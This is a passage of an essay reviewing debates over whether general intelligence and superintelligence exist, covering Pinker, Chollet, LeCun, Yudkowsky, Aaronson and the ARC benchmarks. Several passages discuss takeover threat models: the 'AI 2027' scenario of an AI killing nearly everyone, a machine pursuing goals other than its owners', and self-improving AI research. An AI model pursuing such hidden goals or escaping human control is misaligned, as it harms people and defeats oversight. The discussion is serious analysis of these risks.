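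Some discoveries don't have to wait at all. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that the physics Einstein needed for special relativity was available by 1862, so a fast enough mind could have found the theory 43 years earlier.

Ernest Davis, who also took part in the discussion, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and Darwinian evolution. He thought the scientist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident of much more.

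The historical record partly supports Davis. *Einstein-Years*, a 2022 post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, tests the example against the 76 years Einstein actually lived. He spent his last few decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as the author knows, made no useful progress. The post argues that Einstein's background and temperament suited certain problems, and that the problems that interested him eventually stopped being ones he could solve. The author doesn't blame old age, and a thousand more years would probably not have helped.

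The post still ends up closer to Aaronson than to Pinker. A century of physicists found the Standard Model, the accepted theory of subatomic particles, which Einstein alone would not have found in the same time. A program that simulated a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time, would therefore keep making discoveries. It would take far more resources than simulating one Einstein, and the author sees no evidence that anyone is close to building it. But technology can be copied and scaled up in ways that evolution can't rely on, so *Einstein-Years* concludes that superintelligence is neither inconceivable nor incoherent.

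The Standard Model is a mixed example, though, because those physicists also had a century of particle accelerators and cosmic-ray detectors. The post's other example, string theory, began as an attempt to explain accelerator data. Physicists later developed it into a theory of gravity largely without experiments, and no experiment has confirmed it. A simulated community of physicists might well produce many string theories but have to wait for someone to build a collider to test them.

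### From incoherent to not physically realizable

When the debate resumed in July 2022, Pinker explained what he had meant by calling superintelligence incoherent. He wrote that people can define the word, just as they can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise a superintelligence if they met one. He meant only that it is not "physically realizable". He compared it to Superman's powers. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, each using its own technology, but no single "superpower" does both.

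Aaronson rightly saw this as a big change of position. A square circle is a contradiction, while a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that breaks the laws of physics. If superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, Pinker needs to name a law of physics or a fact about brains that rules it out, and he doesn't. Like Kaura, Aaronson pointed to the biological limits on human brains, and added that evolution was not selecting for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be odd if the human brain were anywhere near the physical limit of intelligence.

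Pinker answered that a superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device that plays music, sends messages, keeps a calendar, orders food and does difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably object that these abilities have nothing in common and that no single "superpower" could provide them all. This is a strong reply to the talk of gadgets, because the general-purpose computer does provide them all and has replaced many separate gadgets.

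By the end of the exchange Pinker had moved to a third position, that a machine that surpasses humans at everything may be physically possible but very hard to make and hardly worth having. He compared it to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that engineers expected in the middle of the last century. Driving alone had defeated many well-funded companies, and he asked his readers to multiply that difficulty by every other human skill.

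The comparison with vacuum cleaners is much easier to defend than the one with square circles, but it is less reassuring because it makes Pinker's claim a forecast about engineering and money, and forecasts can be wrong. Kelly's claim also became a forecast when he gave a singularity a small probability. Pinker made some forecasts in 2022 that we can now check.

### The 2022 statements in 2026

Pinker wrote in June 2022 that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. This claim about the present was not quite true, since companies such as Jasper were already selling a GPT-3 service that wrote marketing copy. His reason was that the program only extrapolated text and had no way to take in or express what a person intended, which implied a forecast as well.

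Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3, and people soon used it for all three tasks. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The episode shows that lawyers took up the tool quickly and that Pinker was right to distrust what it wrote. He still distrusted it in 2025. In *Steven Pinker*, an interview for *The Times*, Marriott (2025) reports that he seldom used AI, regarded made-up answers as "built into the architecture" of language models, and therefore doubted the wilder predictions about office work.

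In July 2022 Pinker wrote that AI appeared to be "years if not decades" from driving better than people. By the spring of 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in several American cities. The wait was years rather than decades, at least for taxis in cities that a company has mapped in detail. Aaronson had thought this limited form of self-driving was close, and had warned that regulation and public fear would slow its wider use.

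These two outcomes have opposite implications for Pinker's theory. Waymo succeeded much as he said engineers would, by working for many years on the single problem of driving, so its car is a very good gadget. The language models that now handle email weren't made for that purpose. The same model also writes legal briefs, computer programs and mathematical proofs, which makes it much harder to describe as a collection of gadgets for separate purposes.

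He also doubted that larger models would avoid the mistakes of smaller ones, though he allowed that they might. Earlier models had failed to work out how many trophies are on a table if there are two and somebody adds another. Alexander notes that GPT-4 could do this, that GPT-5 could solve harder problems, and that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a proof is a long chain of stepwise, abstract reasoning, which Pinker had said in 2019 was beyond AI.

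None of this refutes Pinker's view of the human mind. In the 2022 essay he separated the question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the question of how to build useful AI. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, or 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child talks fairly well after three years. That difference is good evidence that children learn differently, but it turned out to be a poor basis for predicting what a machine could eventually learn from all those words.

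### Unmoved in 2026

In March 2023, *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Pinker calling talk of an existential threat "unmoored" from cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He complained that people who make this case pile one dubious assumption on another. In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates are a spectator sport. He wrote that the dangers of AI are real but that most of the doomer scenarios are "preposterous".

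The first argument in that letter, as Alexander quotes it, is the one from 2019. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that increases from animals to dull humans, smart humans and superintelligence. He writes that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point such models will surpass humans. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason for it to do so just below human level. This is a good reply to someone who keeps expecting the improvement to stop. It doesn't answer the point about experiments, because a model can improve on every test and still have to wait for a clinical trial.

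Pinker's essay of November 2026 begins with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction through AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical review *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, says Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". Pinker was a guest on a podcast a few days after the essay came out, and Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces the episode by asking what "superintelligence" actually means.

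### Modest benefits and ordinary dangers

Pinker doesn't believe in the massacre in "AI 2027", and he doesn't believe in its cures either, at least not as the work of one superintelligent machine. The benefits he mentions are better vehicles, translators and predictions of how proteins fold. He allows that strokes of genius can speed up discovery, but only as fast as laboratories and clinical trials permit. He told Aaronson that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on "half a trillion diseases and their cures".

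Pinker is therefore consistent, because he rejects the idea of general intelligence and doesn't count on anything that would require it. An investor who dismisses AI takeover but buys shares on the promise of AGI is inconsistent. Anyone who uses Pinker's argument against the danger also has to accept his low expectations for AI.

The dangers Pinker accepts are ordinary ones. In the 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he listed mass unemployment from systems that replace workers, unfair sorting by systems that classify people, and fraud using systems that fool people. He expected each to need a different mix of policies and patches, much as falls, fires and drownings do. According to Robbins, by 2026 Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Robbins also writes that Pinker treats AI's need for chips and electricity as a safeguard against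 an apocalypse, since people supply both.

Pinker also argues against the larger danger by separating intelligence from goals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in 2019, and he argued that the wish to dominate is a product of primate evolution that a machine need not share. The first point is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a premise of the argument for catastrophe. Aaronson replied that a machine wouldn't need a lust for power to be dangerous. People have driven at least 900 animal species extinct, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them.

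In the 2019 chapter, Pinker also argues that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would be clever enough to understand what its owners meant, so it wouldn't turn them into paper clips by mistake. But if being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand its owners perfectly and still pursue another goal.

Even without such a machine, gadgets might bring more than ordinary dangers. Aaronson asked what would happen if Pinker were right and every AI kept to a narrow goal, such as writing a hit romantic comedy, but did it better than the best people in the world. Humans would then live in something like a preschool or a retirement home run by AI, without anyone having meant harm. A commenter on the same post imagined somebody telling a program with superhuman coding ability to hack a country's banks and electrical grid.

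A tool that does this fits Pinker's definition of a gadget because it has a goal and an environment, and nothing in his theory limits how good it can get. He would presumably want a patch for it, as for falls and fires. That approach worked for household accidents because they happen one at a time, so engineers could study thousands of them before changing a design. An attack on a whole country's grid might leave no time to learn from it.

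## François Chollet: from denying general intelligence to building it

François Chollet is a French computer scientist known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. In 2017, while working at Google, he wrote in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". Eight years later he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started Ndea, a research laboratory whose goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is at least worth checking whether Chollet denies general intelligence while promising to build it, an accusation that would be hard to make against Kelly or Pinker because neither promises AGI.

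### The case against an explosion

Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had imagined. He expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI over centuries, but he thought such an AI could no more create something greater than itself than any one of us can. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that studies the dangers of superhuman AI.

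In Chollet's view, every known intelligence is specialised. A Go program is specialised in playing Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands, a mouth and moving eyes.

He also thought that most of what makes people clever lies outside their heads. Children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, can't acquire language when they return. A gifted person ten thousand years ago couldn't read and probably spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't by itself speed up a factory. Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great open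 problems and take over the world, but they don't. He restated the objection in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on an implicit definition of intelligence.

Chollet's other main argument was that systems that improve themselves tend in practice to advance at a steady pace or level off, because bottlenecks hold them back. Many such systems already exist. Robots help to make better robots, for example, and investors use their profits to make more profits. His main example was science, where he judged that physicists had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving not much faster than in 1920.

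### Three boxes and the no free lunch theorem

Chollet said we know "for a fact" that intelligence can't be general, because of the no free lunch theorem. According to this theorem, all search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search in the 1990s, and a very small case shows why it holds.

Three closed boxes in a row each contain a 0 or a 1, and the task is to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, from 000 to 111. Someone who opens them from left to right finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight arrangements, failing only with 000 and 001, where the first two boxes both contain 0. Any other order also succeeds within two tries in six arrangements, though not always the same six. Looking in one box before choosing the next doesn't help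 either, because across all eight arrangements the content of one box gives no information about the others.

Now suppose that the numbers never decrease from left to right. Only four arrangements are left: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Opening the last box first finds a 1 immediately on three of them, while opening the first box first does so on only one. The pattern has made one method much better than another. The other four arrangements cancel this advantage exactly:

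| Arrangements | A 1 at once in the last box | A 1 at once in the first box |
|---|---|---|
| Never decreasing: 000, 001, 011, 111 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The rest: 010, 100, 101, 110 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The theorem is true, but it limits AI only if the problems that AI faces are as free of pattern as the full set of eight. Real problems have patterns. Unsupported objects will fall tomorrow as they do today, for example, and a method that relies on such regularities beats one that doesn't. The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over every possible problem, an engineer does no better than a chimpanzee or a random guesser, yet engineers are still useful. Scott Aaronson, whose comment MIRI reproduces, thought it "not a promising sign" that Chollet had cited the theorem. Yann LeCun has also used it.

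### Yudkowsky's coins

In his reply, Yudkowsky uses rules for predicting coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns.

The simplest rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

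(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives one half before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin's true bias is 73%, the rule gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips. It does just as well if the bias is 7%, where the fixed rule would keep predicting heads.

No rule does better than a constant 50-50 guess when averaged over every possible sequence of flips. But someone who believes all sequences are equally likely must still guess 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row, whereas Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 1,001 in 1,002. Trying to learn also does very little harm when there is nothing to learn. If a fair coin comes up heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule assigns that sequence about 25 times less probability than the 50-50 rule does. But if a biased coin comes up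 heads 730 times, Laplace's rule assigns the sequence more than 10⁴⁶ times more probability.

People can find patterns that Laplace's rule misses. If a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule converges on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. No real computer could run it, but it marks the upper limit of generality. Yudkowsky places the human mind between Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction, and thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same way. Humans have walked on the Moon, though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it.

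This answers the argument from the theorem. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal and applies it only to large differences, so it doesn't rank every mind on a single scale. It is closer to dominance, since a more general method does nearly as well as a less general one on the problems that suit the less general method, and much better on others. If people can be more general than octopuses in this way, a machine could in principle be more general than people. This doesn't settle how soon anyone could build such a machine or how much power it would have.

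### What a chimpanzee could have argued

Yudkowsky tests most of Chollet's other arguments by asking whether they would also prove that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies, live in groups and depend on their surroundings, and humans still outclass them. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't limit what a human can do. Yudkowsky also argues that we can't learn much about machines from human geniuses, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and Einstein's wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

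Yudkowsky responds to the claim that knowledge lies mostly in culture with the example of Go. Players built up their understanding of the game over many generations. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules, surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. He sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't overtake human reasoning or scientific method in the same way.

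One fairly good reason is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which let AlphaGo Zero play nearly five million games in those three days. Nobody can run five million exact simulations of a cancer patient, so Kelly's bottleneck still applies to medicine. The comparison with Go works better for mathematics and programming.

Yudkowsky also mentions the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who beat thousands of players working together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He takes this to show that many brains don't add up to one very good one. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games, so the match shows that crowds are inefficient, not that a clever individual can do without a civilization.

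### Straight lines and feedback loops

Chollet's argument about steady progress is harder to dismiss. In terms of Bostrom's equation, he was in effect describing the case Benthall raised, in which recalcitrance rises along with intelligence and progress stays steady.

Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck, because people find ways around them. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, though, and blamed bureaucracy. The two were partly measuring different things, since the number of great discoveries per decade can stay level while the economy that uses them keeps doubling. Someone worried about danger would care more about what the discoveries make possible than about their number.

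The history Chollet cites also includes a huge increase in the number of scientists. If physics needed ever more researchers to keep moving at the same pace, a sudden supply of artificial researchers ought to speed it up, at least for a while. But Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and he guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. For that to be true, thinking would have to take up about 98% of researchers' time, by the same arithmetic as for Pinker's laboratory scientists. This is surely too high for anyone who spends weeks waiting for a model to train, although Yudkowsky expected faster thinkers to choose smaller experiments. Even a threefold speed-up would mean that brains are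 a bottleneck.

Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who later commented on Aaronson's debate with Pinker, was more sympathetic. Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it (Barak 2017, *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*). Barak noted that an algorithm could already beat most people at IQ tests and expected one to reach an IQ of 300 soon, but didn't think anyone could use the score to judge what to fear. Barak also agreed that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence. The example was William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

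Barak disagreed with Chollet about science, which Barak thought was accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build computers. Even simulated people of average ability would speed up discovery if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. But Barak expected the acceleration to come mostly from better tools.

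Barak accepted much of Chollet's criticism without being reassured by it. Barak stopped treating intelligence as the thing to worry about, and thought that seeing algorithms as a new species was no more useful than seeing the weather as a god. Barak still sided "with the alarmists" about technology that people can't fully predict and that could have very bad consequences, and saw a real chance that people would create something that destroyed them.

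### Intelligence as efficiency

Two years after the essay, Chollet offered a definition of intelligence under which some systems can be more general than others. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The full formula is long, but its core is a ratio, averaged over the tasks in the range:

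intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalizing is, roughly, how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, they have equal skill but the first is more intelligent. A programmer can give a program any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

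This gives a system a number, but only after someone has chosen the range of tasks and the weight of each. So Chollet was not adopting the single-scale view, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still object that no way of choosing the weights is neutral.

Chollet also narrowed his use of the no free lunch theorem. In the 2019 paper he acknowledged that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, while the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection, which is essentially Yudkowsky's point. But he denied that human intelligence is universal even over that selection. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but bad at finding the longest one. He concluded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which is enough for most people who talk about AGI.

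### The ARC tests

The paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, so memorising material from the internet shouldn't help much.

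For several years language models did very badly on the original test, which was consistent with Chollet's view of them as curves fitted to data. In the chapter *Future of AI* of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a trained model to a static database, which can store and retrieve information but can't adapt to something new. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

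He and his colleagues responded with harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine ideas in new ways, and The Decoder reports that o3 scored only 1 to 2% on it. By December 2026, however, the best entry in the annual contest had scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Chollet had said in advance that the tests would measure the gap between machines and people, so they have to change as that gap changes, though sceptics may call this moving the goalposts.

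His vocabulary was also changing. By 2024 Chollet was writing that the point of general intelligence is to deal with novelty and uncertainty, and he has said in an interview that a human "is generally intelligent". ARC Prize, the foundation he and Knoop set up to run the tests, says its benchmark "measures general intelligence". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition measures generality against people, whom Chollet had used in 2017 as an example of specialisation.

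### Ndea's promise

Ndea's declared purpose is to develop AGI and use it for "unprecedented scientific progress". According to The Decoder, the kind of system Chollet has in mind would write a small program for each new problem, using building blocks from a library. After solving a problem, it would look for new abstractions that might be useful again and add them to the library, so it would get better at solving problems. The Decoder reports that Chollet hopes to make AI as flexible and inventive as human programmers, and so to speed up science.

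This is a system that improves itself. According to an automatic Summify summary of one of his interviews, Chollet's approach gives priority to recursive self-improvement and aims to remove humans from the continuous improvement loop. In the same summary, he suggests that AGI might turn out to be a program of under 10,000 lines working with a large store of knowledge. Automatic summaries can distort what a speaker emphasises, so the wording shouldn't carry much weight. But the growing library already contains the loop, and if people no longer had to take part in it, one of the brakes Chollet described in 2017 would be gone.

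In 2026 Chollet forecast that AGI would arrive around 2030. In September that year, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the benchmark's games are small and closed, unlike the real world.

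### Making the ball rounder

Chollet still rejects the idea that intelligence can grow without limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell, a blogger who disagrees with him, quotes a post in which Chollet calls it a misconception to see intelligence as something like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. Chollet describes it as a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is almost a sphere can't get much rounder. According to Towell, Chollet also thinks that people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory by using tools.

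There is plausibly a limit, since no learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains, but it is less clear that people are near it. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines, but with OpenAI's own memory features Astra used about half as many moves per level as the typical person who completed it. This doesn't make Astra the more intelligent learner in Chollet's sense, because his formula would count its enormous amount of training against it. But the result suggests that there is plenty of room to improve on ordinary people's performance on at least one kind of unfamiliar task.

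A more serious difficulty is that the ball represents learning efficiency, while danger depends on skill, and Chollet himself distinguished the two in a long paper. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need more than a thousand years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did. The program learned very inefficiently, but it still became better than any human player. Even if a machine learned no more efficiently than a person, it could become far better than anyone at finding flaws in software, given enough practice and enough copies. Chollet might reply that efficiency matters most where there is little data to practise on, as at the edge of science. That seems right, but a limit on efficiency would then protect people only from threats that depend on learning from little data.

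Towell's main objection is that a tool such as a notebook lets someone record 500 variables, but not think about more than seven or so at once. That person will miss a pattern that involves all 500. AlphaFold finds such patterns in proteins. Chollet could fairly answer that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of their tools. Towell is more worried about what happens when nobody can follow how a tool reaches its answers. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, but it would be much harder to check and steer a general system that gave such answers on every subject.

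In his 2018 essay *What Worries Me About AI*, Chollet dismissed fears of a runaway superintelligence but warned that companies and governments could use AI to manipulate people on a large scale, by choosing what appears in their social media feeds and learning from how they react. Social manipulation is one of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, but in Chollet's account, narrow systems following human orders are enough to carry it out.

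Chollet seems at least willing to look at evidence on self-improvement. ARC Prize is now exploring how to test AI systems for recursive self-improvement, and it thanks him for reviewing the announcement. He may expect such tests to confirm that the process is slow.

### What Chollet changed

Chollet's use of the word "general" has changed more than his view of minds. In 2017 he used it to mean doing well on every possible problem, which nothing can do. The AGI that ARC Prize describes has to learn only what people can learn, which people show is possible. He can therefore deny that the first kind of general intelligence exists and try to build the second without contradicting himself.

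Under the new meaning, however, Chollet can no longer use the no free lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. A machine that can learn any skill a human can is able to learn AI research, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it couldn't help design its successor. His case now has to rest on the bottlenecks and the limit to efficiency, which are both compatible with AGI. Each improvement might make the next one harder, so that thousands of artificial researchers add to progress without setting off a runaway process. Chollet can therefore consistently expect AGI without an explosion, but he would have to be right about how quickly the difficulty grows, and nobody has measured that for machines doing the research.

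Chollet has changed his mind about timing. In 2017 he described superhuman AI as something civilization would develop over centuries, and by 2026 he expected AGI within a few years. AGI that only matches people is less than superhuman AI, but that difference is too small to explain so large a change. He had good reasons to change his mind, since he set machines a test he thought would be hard for them and they passed it sooner than he had predicted.

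Ndea's promise of unprecedented scientific progress is harder to reconcile with the essay, in which Chollet argued that better brains would not change progress qualitatively, just as earlier inventions had not, because the bottlenecks lay elsewhere. If that is still true, AGI should not bring such progress. If AGI can get past the bottlenecks in science, it should also be able to get past those in AI research, which does not have to wait for results from patients.

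He could resolve this by expecting a single large jump, after which science would again advance steadily, but several times faster. That would be unprecedented but not an explosion, and it is probably the most charitable reading of his views. But research on pathogens and on breaking into computers would speed up along with medicine, and none of his arguments against a runaway machine gives reason to expect otherwise.

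## Yann LeCun and Meta: no general intelligence, but superhuman machines

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years, until late 2025. Like Chollet in 2017, he says that general intelligence doesn't exist. But he also predicted in one talk that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Many people would call such a machine an AGI, or even a superintelligence.

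### General and universal intelligence

LeCun made the denial most bluntly in December 2025, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave the example of chess, where computers beat people because people don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily do some things that people find hard, such as calculus, but struggle with things that any cat can do. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation of why people don't notice how narrow they are. We are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", he said, but there are many that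 we can't.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined formally in 2007, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, can carry out any computation given the same resources. Hassabis thinks human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

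The condition about time and memory is why Hassabis can count a person as able to play superhuman chess while LeCun can count the same person as hopeless at it. A person with a pencil could, in principle, follow the instructions of a chess program that beats every grandmaster. But such a program may examine 50 million positions before it moves. Somebody who worked through one position a minute, day and night, would need about 95 years to choose a single move.

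Both men make concessions. Hassabis accepts that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He also accepts that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen doesn't play perfect chess, though he finds it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They are willing to suppose that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, and they say people are excellent at adapting to the tasks that mattered in their evolution. But they deny that people are general, because someone with limited time, memory and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

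This is true if every possible problem counts. Suppose a doctor asks ten yes-or-no questions and then decides whether to operate. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, so the number of possible rules for making the decision is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a negligible fraction of these rules, but nearly all of them are patternless lists that no doctor would want.

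The dispute has little bearing on the danger. LeCun accepts that people are general across the problems they can imagine, and those include designing AI systems, finding flaws in software and persuading voters. A machine could be dangerous, or useful, without mastering anything else. His chess example even makes superhuman machines easier to believe in. If people are bad at chess without noticing, they may be bad at other things too, and a machine would have plenty of room to do better.

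### Seven definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, from planning to abstract thinking. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for almost any occupation. They reply with the example of Carlsen, who is about as good at chess as any human has ever become. Since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better, they conclude that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and only seems good beside other people.

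The example shows that human skill at chess is limited, but generality depends on how many different things someone can do. Carlsen can also give an interview or learn a new card game, which the chess program that beats him can't do.

They then set three conditions for a useful definition of AGI. The goal has to be achievable, a system that counts as "general" really has to be general, and researchers need a way to measure their progress. None of the seven definitions they list passes. Their verdicts on four of them give the idea:

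| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring new skills | Inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" |
| Hassabis: able to do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Legg and Hutter: able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not achievable with finite resources |
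| OpenAI: better than people at most economically valuable work | Not measurable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The consistency condition is too strict. By the same standard, a general store would have to stock every possible object. When Chollet says human intelligence is general in a limited sense, he uses the word as people ordinarily do.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this is more than semantics because the wrong word leads researchers to the wrong goal. They say that someone who believes human intelligence is general will try to build an imitation of a person, which they consider "far too limited a goal". They therefore object to AGI partly because they think it isn't ambitious enough.

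### The replacement goal

They propose to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead. An SAI is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do.

The definition of SAI is more demanding than AGI in most respects. An AGI has to be about as good as people, while an SAI has to be able to become better. AGI usually covers only intellectual work, but SAI covers any task, so plumbing and surgery presumably count, as do useful tasks beyond human ability. SAI is less demanding in one way, since it may need time to learn each task, but many definitions of AGI allow for that too. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues limit the goal to important tasks and leave it to others to say how to decide which tasks are important.

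They also say that an SAI needn't have mastered all human tasks at once. With enough training, it can beat people at any given task, but it might get worse at chess while it learns medicine, so it may never beat them at everything at the same time.

This difference would matter less for a program than for a human being. A trained surgeon can't return to the age of eighteen and train as a lawyer instead, but an engineer can copy a program before it learns anything, train one copy in surgery and another in law, and keep both. With a thousand copies, the owner would have a thousand superhuman specialists. Their combined ability profile could dominate any person's, although no single copy's did. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them into larger systems.

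The argument for catastrophe doesn't require more generality than SAI has. Its first two steps require a machine that can do AI research. Humans can do AI research, so an SAI could by definition learn to do it better than them. Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how fast it acquires new skills, and a system that was good at designing learning systems could increase that speed. Bottlenecks might still slow it down, and it might never gain a decisive advantage or have harmful goals, but the same is true of AGI.

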